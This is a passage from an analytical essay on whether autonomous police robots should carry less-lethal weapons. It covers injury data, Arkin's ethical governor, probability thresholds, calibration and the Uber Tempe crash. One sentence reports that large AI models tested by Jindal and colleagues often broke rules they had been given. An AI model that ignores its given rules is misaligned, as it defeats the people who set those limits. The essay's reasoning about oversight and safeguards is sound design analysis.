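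How badly a projectile injures someone depends heavily on where it hits. Haar and colleagues found that 261 of 310 eye injuries caused permanent blindness, while only 7 of 738 injuries to arms and legs caused permanent disability. About half of the deaths came from hits to the head or neck. Police can't reliably prevent such injuries by aiming low, because the projectiles often fly unpredictably. Several studies reported projectiles hitting bystanders or peaceful demonstrators instead of the intended target.

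Projectiles can kill at close range and are inaccurate at long range, and officers find it difficult to judge distance while everyone is moving. A robot might do this better than a person, because it could measure the distance with a laser and be programmed not to fire outside a set range. But it would still have to predict whether the target was about to duck into the projectile's path.

Physicians for Human Rights updated the review with studies published from 2016 to 2021, which covered 2,190 people. At least 12 of them died and 945 suffered a permanent disability. The death rate had fallen to about 0.5% and the disability rate had risen to 43%. Metal birdshot, a hunting ammunition that police in several countries have fired at protesters, caused 82% of the injuries, so these changes don't show that rubber bullets had become less deadly or more disabling.

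The newer data show most clearly that robots shouldn't carry weapons that scatter several projectiles at once. Physicians for Human Rights wants to prohibit these weapons because nobody can aim them at one person or one part of the body. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* found that they cause most of the reported eye injuries. Single projectiles are also dangerous. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* describes a 24-year-old man who needed intensive care for bleeding in and around his brain after being hit by what was reportedly a rubber bullet.

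The way a chemical irritant is delivered can matter more than the substance itself. Physicians for Human Rights identified more than 100,000 people injured by tear gas and pepper spray since 2015, and at least 14 deaths, all 14 caused by the impact of a canister. A robot that sprays an irritant instead of launching canisters would avoid this risk.

Its first report, in 2016, helped lead to the United Nations' 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement. In the second, the organization recommends that police stop relying solely on manufacturers' instructions and that independent experts help test each weapon's accuracy, reliability and risk of killing. For a robot, those tests would have to include the weapon mounted on the robot, because a launcher that is accurate on a bench may not be accurate on a small drone that recoils when it fires.

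### Whether police use a milder weapon more often

Many critics of less-lethal weapons argue that police will use them more often because they seem harmless. Under the invented death rates above, a robot would have to shock 333 times as many people with a Taser as it would shoot with a gun to kill the same number, and no plausible increase in use is that large. But this comparison only works if the Taser replaces a gun. If the robot shocks people whom an officer would have talked to or waited for, each shock adds harm.

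Until March 2010, only sergeants and field training officers in the Chicago Police Department had access to Tasers. The department then gave them to patrol officers as well. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) examines the effect with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes in a group affected by a policy with changes in an unaffected group. Taser use rose sharply, and at first there was little sign that Tasers were replacing other kinds of force. After the department retrained its officers, they substituted Tasers more often for both more serious and milder force.

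Fewer officers were injured, but the number of injured civilians did not change, and neither did the injury rate per incident. The study found no evidence that police used their guns less. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019) looked specifically at guns and reached the same conclusion. Shootings are rare enough that a small fall could be hard to detect, so these results don't rule out that Tasers prevent some. But the Chicago data don't support the expectation that less-lethal robots would reduce police shootings.

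However, Ariel, Lawes and colleagues report in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* that in an experiment with the City of London Police, officers with Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without them. Unarmed officers who accompanied the Taser carriers used force 19% more often. Researchers assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 frontline shifts between June 2016 and June 2017, according to The Independent's *Police officers armed with Tasers more likely to be attacked*.

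The officers drew their Tasers only nine times and shocked two people, according to the University of Cambridge, although people often cite this result as evidence that police overuse milder weapons. The rest of the increase must have come from other kinds of force. The researchers think that the visible weapon made encounters more hostile. Assaults on officers also doubled, but there were only six on shifts with Tasers and three on shifts without. If there were equally many shifts of each kind and Tasers made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. Complaints against the police went down.

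Carrying a Taser won't make a robot's software more aggressive, but it might have that effect on the people around it. The 19% increase among unarmed colleagues is probably the most relevant result, because the robot's human partner would be in their position. If she also became readier to use force, restricting the robot's weapon would not limit the force she used.

The software could still use a milder weapon more often for a reason that has nothing to do with aggression. Suppose its designers score the harm of a wrong trigger as *h* and the harm of a missed trigger as *m*, and program it to minimize expected harm. It should then use force whenever the probability that force is justified exceeds

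*h* / (*h* + *m*)

If both harms score 100, the robot needs a probability above 50% that a person is a threat before it fires. If a Taser reduces *h* to 10, it needs only about 9%, so it would shock a man with a phone even after concluding that he was probably harmless. This follows correctly from the harm scores, but the additional shocks offset much of the safety gained from using a less harmful weapon. A department can prevent this by requiring as much certainty for a Taser as for a gun, though this would also cause more missed triggers.

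### An experiment with robots that only distract

An unarmed robot might also do some good. McClurg and Alan Wagner, colleagues at Pennsylvania State University, tested this in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025). They recruited men from universities to play a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. Each had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and teachers as he could. In most trials, two autonomous robots, one on each floor, tried to distract him.

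Some robots followed five metres behind the shooter. Others raced to where their software predicted he would be in five seconds. The researchers also varied what the robots did when they got there. Each group had 30 participants.

| Robots | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Race ahead, no other distraction | 32.1 |
| Race ahead with siren and flashing lights | 29.2 |
| Race ahead with siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |
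| Follow behind with siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |

The most disruptive robots reduced the number of victims by 46.6%, a result that remained statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses. Across all the robots, the reduction was 25.5%, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after the correction (*p* = .057). Most of the benefit seems to have come from the smoke. Adding a siren and lights to a robot that raced ahead made no clear difference, but adding smoke as well cut the number of victims by more than a third.

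McClurg gave the robots ideal conditions. They had no sensor errors or delays, moved 30% faster than the participant could walk, and received his location from the school's cameras. The participants were role-players, not real shooters, although an earlier comparison had found that role-players fired about as many shots and hit about as many people as real shooters had. The comparison group without robots came from that earlier work. Nobody tested whether the smoke would slow down students trying to escape, and a real shooter could learn to ignore the robots or destroy them.

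Because every participant was a shooter, the experiment can't show how often such a robot would confront the wrong person. It does suggest that this mistake could do much less harm than it would with an armed robot. If a robot like this had responded to the clarinet that ZeroEyes mistook for a gun, the student would have faced a siren and a corridor full of smoke. This could have caused panic or an asthma attack, but the robot wouldn't have fired a Taser at anyone. The experiment also suggests that a department can take away a robot's weapons without making it useless in an emergency.

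### Less-lethal drones in American schools

Some American schools are now installing drones for the same purpose. Campus Guardian Angel, a system made by the Texas company Mithril Defense, keeps small drones in boxes inside the school. When someone presses a panic button, pilots in Austin fly them towards the attacker. The drones can use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and as a last resort they can ram the attacker at 60 miles per hour (CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*).

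Mithril's drones are remotely operated. The company told Geo News that artificial intelligence does not fly them (*Drones to fight school shooters?*, 2026), so they provide no evidence about a machine's judgement. They are still an example of narrow limits on place and task, because they stay inside one set of buildings and launch only after staff report an attacker. Mithril says it does not plan to arm them with lethal weapons.

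The ramming shows a gap in rules that only list permitted weapons. Each drone weighs about two pounds, and at 60 miles per hour it would hit as hard as if it had been dropped from about 37 metres, the height of a 12-storey building. It could kill someone with a blow to the head, even though its only weapon is a pepper gel. A rule meant to cap the harm would also have to limit the robot's weight and speed.

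Speed is the main argument for the system. The company aims to launch within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. The Antioch High School shooting lasted 17 seconds, so even if someone had pressed the button at the first shot, a drone that took 15 seconds to reach the attacker would have arrived when the shooting was almost over. A drone might have done more in a longer attack such as the one in Uvalde, Texas, where police took 77 minutes to confront and kill the gunman.

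The same urgency weakens control over the use of force. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026) reports that Mithril's chief executive, Justin Marston, said the company would ask local police for permission but would not wait for it in an emergency. A company employee who may be hundreds of miles away therefore decides in the first seconds whether to use force, and there may be no officer on the scene. Sinclair would not allow a police robot on patrol to use force unless a human partner was present.

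Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes a team in which one member tracks the attacker, another chooses camera views, and a tactical commander, usually with hostage-rescue experience, oversees the response. Such a team can apply more human judgement than a single officer with a robot beside her. But it still relies on cameras, so a replica gun or a hidden hand could mislead the whole team.

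By October 2026, Deltona High School in Florida had begun using the system. Three more schools in Florida and five in Georgia were preparing to adopt it, and each state had provided about $550,000. At least five of the participating schools did not yet have a working system. A spokesperson in Broward County, Florida, said the district had not authorized any specific drone capabilities, including pepper spray.

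No one has used the drones in a real school shooting. Marston acknowledges that they can't break through doors and that a gunman could shoot them down. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant quoted in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026), considers the approach impractical and based on wrong assumptions about how attacks happen. The demonstrations show that trained pilots can find and surround a dummy, but they can't show how often staff will raise a false alarm or what a pilot will do when the person on the screen is a frightened student holding something dark.

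### Whether to allow less-lethal robots at all

The Policing Project, which drafts model rules for American police, proposes a moratorium on all use of force by police robots. It would cover lethal and less-lethal weapons, as well as using a robot to physically threaten someone. Opponents of armed robots worry that officers will use force more readily against someone they see on a screen. They also point out that weapons can misfire and that criminals could hack the robots. The Policing Project adds that American police already face too little oversight and have too much protection from lawsuits for such a risk to be reasonable.

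Supporters reply that distance could save lives. An officer who sends a robot into the kitchen doesn't have to stand within reach of a knife, so she may use a Taser where she would otherwise have drawn a gun. The Chicago study doesn't refute this, because those officers still had to face the suspect themselves. But it shows that police won't necessarily shoot fewer people just because they have an alternative. Supporters would need to show that robots replace guns in practice, and nobody has tested that yet.

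Sinclair has a more tactical reason for allowing some force. He doubts that police agencies will accept a strict ban, and he hopes that fairly permissive rules for remotely operated and less-lethal robots will persuade them to keep firearms off autonomous robots. The Policing Project also fears that, without any rules, a badly handled attempt to arm robots could turn the public against harmless ones, such as those used in search and rescue.

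A moratorium would be the most reliable way to cap harm, but it would also have drawbacks. The Policing Project would generally forbid police robots to obstruct people's movement, except to rescue people or keep them away from hazards. Police could not use a robot like McClurg's to get in a shooter's way unless a court or department read the hazard exception broadly. The wording also applies only to policing agencies, so it might not cover a private company whose pilots fly pepper-gel drones through a school.

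## Writing the force criteria and making inaction the default

If a department lets an autonomous robot carry a Taser, someone has to write down when the robot may fire it, using conditions that software can test. A manual for human officers can be less exact, because it can require "reasonable" force and leave the rest to training and common sense.

A military prototype called the ethical governor shows what such conditions might look like. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built it in 2009 with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), it is generally credited as the first program to reason explicitly about ethics. It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within set bounds. The prototype sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware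 that carries it out, and it blocks attacks that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement, a military's own orders about when to fire.

### How the ethical governor decides

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a series of checks that a proposed attack has to pass:

1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty.
2. Every prohibition must be false. One of them forbids attacks on targets near a cultural landmark.
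3. At least one obligation must be true, such as an order to attack enemy convoys.
4. The robot must find a proportionate way to attack. It searches its weapons and firing positions for a combination that is likely to stop the target while doing as little other damage as possible.

If any check fails, the governor suppresses the attack. It reports which rule blocked the attack so that the robot can make a new plan and its commander knows what happened. If uncertainty about the target is too high, the robot can try to get a better look instead of firing.

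This inaction default is demanding because the robot may attack only if an obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. Adding a prohibition can only make attacks rarer, while adding an obligation can only make them more common, since any single obligation is enough when no prohibition applies.

The default seems not to protect things the robot fails to detect, though. Uncertainty about the target stops the robot, but the governor tests its prohibitions against facts that the robot has recorded about the scene. If the robot overlooks a landmark, it presumably records nothing about one, so the prohibition isn't triggered and the attack can go ahead.

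A police designer could close this gap by changing the criterion from "no bystander detected" to "line of fire confirmed clear." The robot meets the first whenever it fails to see a bystander, but it meets the second only if it has looked and can see the whole line of fire. In a dark kitchen with a half-open door behind the man, the robot would fire under the first wording and hold back under the second.

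### What the simulation tested

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone armed with missiles and bombs. They set the drone's other software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside a zone where the drone was allowed to attack. The governor stopped the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property.

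In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected bomb positions that would have damaged either building and selected one that spared both, although it might have killed the people in the taxi. The designers had written a table of how much civilian harm was allowed at each level of military importance, and this attack was within the limit. They described the table's values as purely hypothetical.

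The drone identified the enemy correctly in both cases, so the scenarios show that the logic works when its inputs are right. They don't test what happens when the drone mistakes mourners for soldiers. Arkin and colleagues state that they assume accurate identification is achievable. They said it was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but expected machines to overtake people at it eventually. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), Arkin said his team never intended to field the system.

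### Turning the checks into police criteria

The same structure could hold rules for a police robot, although most of the rules would change.

| Check | Military governor | Police robot |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The target is an enemy combatant | This man, and nobody else in the room, is the one making the threat |
| Prohibitions | The target is near a hospital or landmark, or outside the mission area | The man has given up, the line of fire is not confirmed clear, or only the robot is in danger |
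| Obligation | An order covers this kind of target | Someone faces immediate serious injury, and no milder option would prevent it |
| Proportionality | Some weapon and position would keep civilian harm acceptable | A shock would do less harm than it prevents, including any harm from the fall |

The obligation check changes the most. In the military version, a human commander specifies the obligation before the mission, and it can cover a whole class of targets. Police have no class of people whom they may attack on sight. A department that wrote an obligation as broad as "stop violent suspects" would be giving the robot a general licence to use force, limited only by the prohibitions.

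A programmer can code some of the *Graham* factors more fully than others. The severity of the offence is the easiest to code, because the dispatcher's system already assigns a type to each call. But that type is based on what the caller said, and "domestic violence" can mean anything from a shouting match to a stabbing.

A programmer can code parts of the test for an immediate threat. The robot can estimate what someone is holding, how far away the nearest person is and how quickly the gap is closing, but it can't measure intent. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) describes a similar problem in war. A drone hunting armed men would have to distinguish an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even then, it could not identify the combatants, because in many places men carry weapons as a matter of honour. In much of the United States, people may lawfully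 carry a gun, so a robot that correctly detected one would often be legally wrong to treat the person carrying it as a threat.

Resistance is even harder to identify, because a man who keeps hold of an object may not have heard or understood the order. Designers could at least make the robot treat a lack of response as uncertainty rather than refusal, so that the criterion stays unmet until there is evidence that he understood.

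The most difficult obstacle is the requirement to consider the totality of the circumstances, because nobody can list them all in advance. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin acknowledges that ethical rules are usually abstract, their conditions mean different things in different contexts, and they often conflict in a particular case. Even when a rule clearly applies, the action it calls for may be vague.

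He gets round this by coding only the rules that matter for one narrow kind of mission, an approach he calls bounded morality. Designers of police robots could do something similar. Their criteria only have to pick out some encounters in which force would clearly be reasonable, not reproduce the whole *Graham* test, and the robot can leave all other encounters to officers. One such case might be a man who keeps stabbing someone after a warning.

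Even a rule this narrow could go wrong if it were carelessly written. A father forcing an adrenaline injector into a struggling child's thigh might meet its criteria, and he might well ignore a robot's warning. The robot could see the scene clearly and still shock him. More confidence in what it saw wouldn't prevent this, because the fault would be in the rule.

Arkin's group later adapted the governor for a small humanoid robot that watches a person with Parkinson's disease and their carer, and steps in when, for example, they start shouting at each other. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides. Arkin told Weng that the hard part is recognizing when someone, especially the patient, is losing their dignity. If this robot misreads an argument, it interrupts two people for no reason, whereas a police robot that makes the same mistake may give one of them an electric shock.

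### How certain the robot should be

A robot will rarely be completely certain that its criteria hold, so its designers have to decide how much certainty is enough. Let *q* be the probability that force is justified, and let *h* and *m* again be the harm scores for a wrong trigger and a missed trigger. If the robot uses force, the expected harm is (1 − *q*)*h*. If it holds back, the expected harm is *qm*. Force is the less harmful choice only if

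(1 − *q*)*h* < *qm*

which rearranges to

*q* > *h* / (*h* + *m*)

This formula made the Taser robot so ready to fire when its designers gave a shock a low harm score. If a wrong trigger does nine times as much harm as a missed one, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9.

But the formula alone doesn't favour inaction. If a woman is about to be stabbed, failing to fire could do far more harm than a wrongful Taser shock, so a robot following the formula would fire on fairly weak evidence. A department that wants it to hold back even then needs another reason, such as the legal requirement that force be a last resort, or doubts about the robot's probability estimates.

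One part of *m* is smaller for a robot than for an officer, because a robot doesn't need to protect itself. Arkin makes the same point about war in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. But the woman on the kitchen floor is in just as much danger whether a robot or an officer comes to help her.

The formula uses the probability that force is justified, which is also easy to confuse with a classifier's confidence score. A classifier might identify an object as a knife with 95% confidence, but whether force is justified also depends on who is holding the knife, what that person is doing and whether the rule properly covers the situation.

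### Whether the robot's confidence means anything

A threshold of 0.9 is only useful if the robot's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that force should be justified in about nine in ten of the encounters to which it gives a probability of 90%. High scores are not always reliable. For example, the image service gave a paper fire extinguisher a score of 94%.

Software that is well calibrated in testing can be badly overconfident on patrol. Suppose its developers test it on staged encounters, half of which justify force, and its 90% scores are right nine times in ten. Evidence that produces a 90% score is then nine times as common in justified encounters as in unjustified ones. In the invented example, unjustified encounters on patrol outnumber justified ones by 999 to 1. The same evidence now gives odds of 9 to 999 that force is justified, a probability of about 0.9%, but the robot would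 still report 90%.

To reach a true 90% probability that force is justified on patrol, the robot would need evidence about 9,000 times as common in encounters that justify force as in the others. The original software in the example triggers in 99% of justified encounters and 1% of the rest, a ratio of only 99.

Restricting the robot's tasks makes the threshold much easier to reach. On the calls that dispatchers flagged for weapons, one encounter in ten justified force, so a ratio of 81 would be enough. The original software would pass if its error rate stayed the same on those calls, but the error rate would probably rise.

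Now suppose the department keeps the robot on all 100,000 calls but requires stronger evidence before it fires. This cuts wrong triggers from 999 to 100 and right ones from 99 to 80. The last row of the table counts a wrong trigger as nine units of harm and a missed trigger as one.

| | Original robot | Stricter gate | Robot that never uses force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right triggers | 99 | 80 | 0 |
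| Wrong triggers | 999 | 100 | 0 |
| Missed triggers | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Total harm | 8,992 | 920 | 100 |

The gate prevents 899 wrong triggers but also blocks 19 right ones, so it is worthwhile unless a missed trigger does more than 47 times as much harm as a wrong one.

But by the department's own harm scores, leaving the Taser off the robot would be better still. Only 44% of the gated robot's triggers are right, far below the 90% needed when a wrong trigger is scored as nine times as harmful as a missed one. The armed robot would beat an unarmed one only if a missed trigger did at least 1.25 times as much harm as a wrong one. So, not counting any shocks the human partner stops, an inaction default can remove nine-tenths of the wrong triggers and still not justify arming the robot.

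If the gated software reports at least 90% every time it fires, it is overconfident, and the department could detect this by comparing its scores with what happened. The comparison needs many encounters, because the robot fires only 180 times in 100,000, and it needs people who can agree on whether force was justified in each case. Good calibration isn't enough by itself, because a robot that gave every encounter a probability of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

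### Why three criteria may be no safer than one

It seems natural to make a robot safer by adding criteria. Suppose it must confirm that the man has a knife, that someone is within his reach and that he has refused an order. Suppose also that it wrongly passes each criterion in 5% of the cases where that criterion is unmet. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly pass all three in

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

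or 0.0125% of cases, which is one in 8,000.

This figure applies only when all three criteria are unmet. In the kitchen, the woman is within reach and the man has kept hold of the object after the officer told him to drop it, but the object is not a knife. The robot needs to make only one mistake, so the chance of a wrong trigger is back to about 5%.

The errors may not be independent either, especially if all three judgements come from one camera. In a dark, blurred picture, a phone can look like a knife, the woman can look closer than she is, and the man's attempt to put the phone down can be invisible. If faults like this cause nearly all the errors, the three criteria will usually fail together, and the rate of wrong triggers will be near 5% even when all three are unmet. A fourth criterion based on the same picture would hardly lower that rate. A depth sensor for the distance, or a microphone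 for the man's reply, would help more because it would tend to fail at different times from the camera.

Each extra criterion also gives the robot another way to fail someone who needs help. If the robot recognizes each criterion 95% of the time when it is met, and its errors are independent, it will recognize all three in 86% of the encounters that justify force. With ten criteria, that falls to 60%. A long list may also not prevent many wrong triggers if the criteria depend on the same camera.

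Designers can make a similar mistake by setting a threshold only for each separate criterion. If the robot is 90% sure of each of three independent criteria, it is only 73% sure that all of them hold. To be 90% sure of all three, it would need to be about 96.5% sure of each. The inaction default should therefore depend on the combined probability as well as the separate ones.

### Letting the robot say that it doesn't know

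A classifier with only the labels "knife" and "phone" will output one of them even when it can't distinguish the two. Designers can instead let it abstain. Under an inaction default, an abstention counts as an unmet criterion.

One way to do this is conformal prediction. Developers run the classifier on examples with known labels and find a cut-off score that the true label clears 95% of the time. On patrol, the robot lists every label that clears the cut-off. The true label will be on the list in about 95% of new cases, if those cases resemble the examples. If the list contains only "knife", the criterion can pass, but if it also contains "phone", the robot abstains.

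That promise holds only on average across all cases. Suppose one object in 1,000 is a knife. The robot may be wrong in 5% of cases, or about 50 of those objects. If it wrongly listed "knife" alone for all 50, the promise would still hold, even though nearly every such listing was wrong. A department would therefore need to check the error rate among the cases that lead to force.

Arkin and colleagues suggest that a robot that abstains should look for better evidence, for instance by moving to where it can see the man's hand. But if it keeps looking until the criteria pass, each look is another chance to make a mistake. If each look had an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing, 100 looks would produce at least one wrong pass 63% of the time. Successive video frames aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. The robot could require several seconds of consistent evidence, but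 that delay may be too long for someone who needs help.

### Keeping the rule check outside the model

Arkin calls the governor a "bolt-on component", and other researchers have built similar separate checks. His UNODA chapter describes underwater vehicles at the US Naval Postgraduate School that stay out of forbidden areas by checking for rule violations in advance. Researchers in Bristol added a layer above a robot's ordinary controller that predicts the consequences of a proposed action and can suggest a better one. They tested it on two small humanoid robots.

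Separation is even more useful for a robot that runs on a large AI model. Writing the force criteria into the model's instructions isn't enough, because the models that Jindal and colleagues tested often broke rules they had been given.

A separate program could control the Taser's power and keep it off outside the assigned flat, after the ten-minute permission expires, or once the robot has fired its single cartridge. These rules would use a map, a clock and a counter, so they would still work even if the model completely misread the scene.

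Rules about threat and resistance are harder to protect in this way because a model still has to interpret the scene. If the same model produces both the proposal to shock the man and the report to the checker that he has a knife, one error will pass both stages. A second model might catch the error, but if it was trained on similar images, it could easily make the same mistake.

A separate check is also easier to inspect. Arkin told Weng that decisions made by explicit logic can be explained, whereas neural networks may give good results without any explanation. After a wrongful shock, investigators could learn from a log of the criteria that the robot had counted "knife" as met at 92%, but not why the model had detected a knife.

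Arkin's team also kept the military version from learning in the field, because they didn't want it to generalize about whom to attack. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) treats this as a defect, since the governor depends entirely on people to adjust it. For a police robot it is probably an advantage, because a department can't test criteria that change during a patrol.

### Tightening the criteria after a mistake

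Arkin and colleagues did allow one kind of change in the field. Their "ethical adaptor" keeps a running score that they call guilt, although they make clear that the robot feels nothing. The score rises when an attack does harm, particularly if the harm exceeds what the robot expected or the mission allowed. As the score passes successive limits, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. The score can't fall during the mission unless an operator overrides it.

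In a simulated example, a bomb killed two noncombatants and damaged a building, neither of which the robot had predicted. The score rose to

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

out of a maximum of 100. The two deaths by themselves contributed only 1.5 points. Nearly all the rest came from exceeding the permitted harm to people and buildings. The researchers chose these numbers arbitrarily for the demonstration, but they show how much moral judgement a designer can hide in a few weights. The factor of 0.75 reflects the importance of the mission, and a more important mission would make the same deaths count for less.

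A police version could be simpler. After one suspected mistaken firing, the robot would be unable to use its Taser until someone had reviewed the incident. Since every robot with the same software may share the fault, the department could disarm the whole fleet. This only works if somebody notices the mistake. If the robot shocks a man because it wrongly detected a knife, it won't raise its score, so the report would usually have to come from the partner or the man himself.

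### Objections to the governor

Many critics doubt the governor will receive the right facts. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies people and situations correctly when the categories depend so heavily on context. Arkin accepts that this is a serious problem. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls his work "baby-steps" and supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier, but he would use such robots only in narrow situations.

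Sparrow agrees that narrow situations make the problem much easier, but he thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, for the foreseeable future. Arkin likewise told Weng that the robots would not suit counterinsurgency. In a separate argument against a complete ban, Arkin names room clearing, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter as suitable missions. The nearest police equivalent might be a gunman alone in an evacuated building. An ordinary patrol is more like the settings both men exclude, because the robot would be among civilians and might not know who was dangerous. Arkin's defence of the governor therefore gives little support to using one in the kitchen.

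He also argues that a robot only has to follow the law better than human soldiers do. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Angry soldiers were about twice as likely to do so. A robot without anger might well avoid such abuse. But recognition errors matter most for the force criteria, and a robot without anger can still make them, for example by mistaking a phone for a knife.

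Sparrow objects that Arkin's standard judges robots only by their results. Someone who thinks people also have a right to be treated in a certain way may reject a robot even if it harms fewer of them. Sparrow himself argues that letting a machine choose whom to kill fails to respect the enemy's humanity, though he admits that the strongest version of this argument holds only if the robot itself, rather than the people who sent it, does the killing. No threshold could answer this objection. The objection is weaker for a robot armed with a Taser than for one with a gun, but a man shocked by a machine when no person had decided to shock him could reasonably make the same complaint.

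In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that Arkin's governor rests on a mistaken view of morality. He says that moral behaviour isn't a matter of correcting deviations from a reference action, and that the design leaves out conscience and dissent. A post on a University of Oxford politics blog similarly says that an autonomous governor would lack judgement. In police work, this matters most when all the criteria are met but something still seems wrong. An officer can hold back for a reason that nobody wrote down, as she might with the father and the injector, whereas the governor can refuse only for the reasons in its list. Strict criteria make such cases rarer, but they can't help the robot recognize them.

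*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses mathematical logic and thought experiments to explore what no moral machine could do. An inaction default softens objections based on such limits, because a robot that can't work out the right answer can stop instead of guessing. It does not remove them, since stopping may also be the wrong answer.

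*Humanitarian Algorithms* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the governor is a bottleneck that could block many legitimate attacks and eventually make a weapon useless to the military. Arkin's team meant it to be a bottleneck, to force a second opinion before any lethal action. The complaint is more persuasive in war, where a robot that rarely attacks may have no purpose. A police robot that almost never uses force can still carry a camera, talk to people or stand in a doorway.

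Matthias's most practical objection is that a military writing the rules for its own ethical governor may prefer lenient ones. The owner of a steam engine, by contrast, wants its governor to work, because a runaway engine would destroy the owner's property. In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), he points to rules of engagement from the Kosovo war that Arkin had quoted. One protected civilians and civilian objects from attack, while another made any enemy aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target, which on his reading would include airliners.

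The governor could settle that conflict, because a true prohibition always overrides an obligation. The airliner would be safe as long as the robot recognized it. But the checks can't detect prohibitions that a department has written too narrowly or harm scores it has set too low. Police have a similar conflict of interest, since the department that writes the criteria may later have to defend a shock in court. Matthias wants the whole program to be open to the public, with independent outsiders designing the moral rules. For a police robot, that would mean publishing the force criteria, the threshold and the harm scores behind it before the first patrol.

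## What an inaction default prevents and what it costs

Even with careful criteria, the robot will be unsure in some encounters, and the inaction default then makes it hold back. Some of the best evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of holding back comes from cars, because their software often has only a second or two to decide whether to brake hard for something it may have misread. The software can make two kinds of error, a wrong trigger when it brakes for nothing and a missed trigger when it fails to brake for a person.

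### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, used the car's records to trace what the software did. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at 44 mph.

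The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between labelling her a vehicle and an unknown object, and later labelled her a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

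The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait for one second in any emergency that called for very hard braking, because the company worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. This "action suppression" was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator in the driver's seat time to take over. But the software didn't alert her when the second began, and she had only just looked up from the centre console, where she kept her phone.

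When the one-second delay ended, avoiding the woman would still have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alarm and prepared to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at about 39 mph.

It is tempting to blame the lost second, but a rough calculation suggests that it mattered less than Uber's other choices. Uber limited how quickly the car could build up its braking. Under that limit, braking as soon as the software predicted the collision would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, which the woman would have been much more likely to survive. Even with the old limit, the car could have stopped if the software had predicted the collision a little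 over a second earlier. (These figures ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.)

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It accepted that a short delay before braking might be reasonable in an experimental system that was bound to raise false alarms, but it criticized Uber for combining the delay with a design that didn't brake when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

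Uber later phased out the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45 and had changed other parts of the software, so this doesn't prove that the delay was useless. But there is no measured benefit to weigh against the risk. A police department that makes its robot wait for more evidence should test how many wrong triggers each extra second prevents.

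It should also give the robot something useful to do during that second, such as sounding a warning, lighting up the kitchen and alerting its partner while it checks the object in the man's hand. These steps require less certainty than a Taser shock does.

The crash also shows the danger of treating uncertainty as a sign of safety. Uber's software assumed that an unknown object was standing still, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. If a robot can't tell whether an object is a knife or a phone, it should hold its fire, but it shouldn't conclude that the woman on the floor is safe.

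The car differs from the robot in an important way because its inaction is itself dangerous. If it doesn't brake, it keeps moving at 40 mph. A stationary robot that doesn't fire usually adds no danger of its own, and the woman comes to harm only if the man attacks her.

### Cars that brake for nothing

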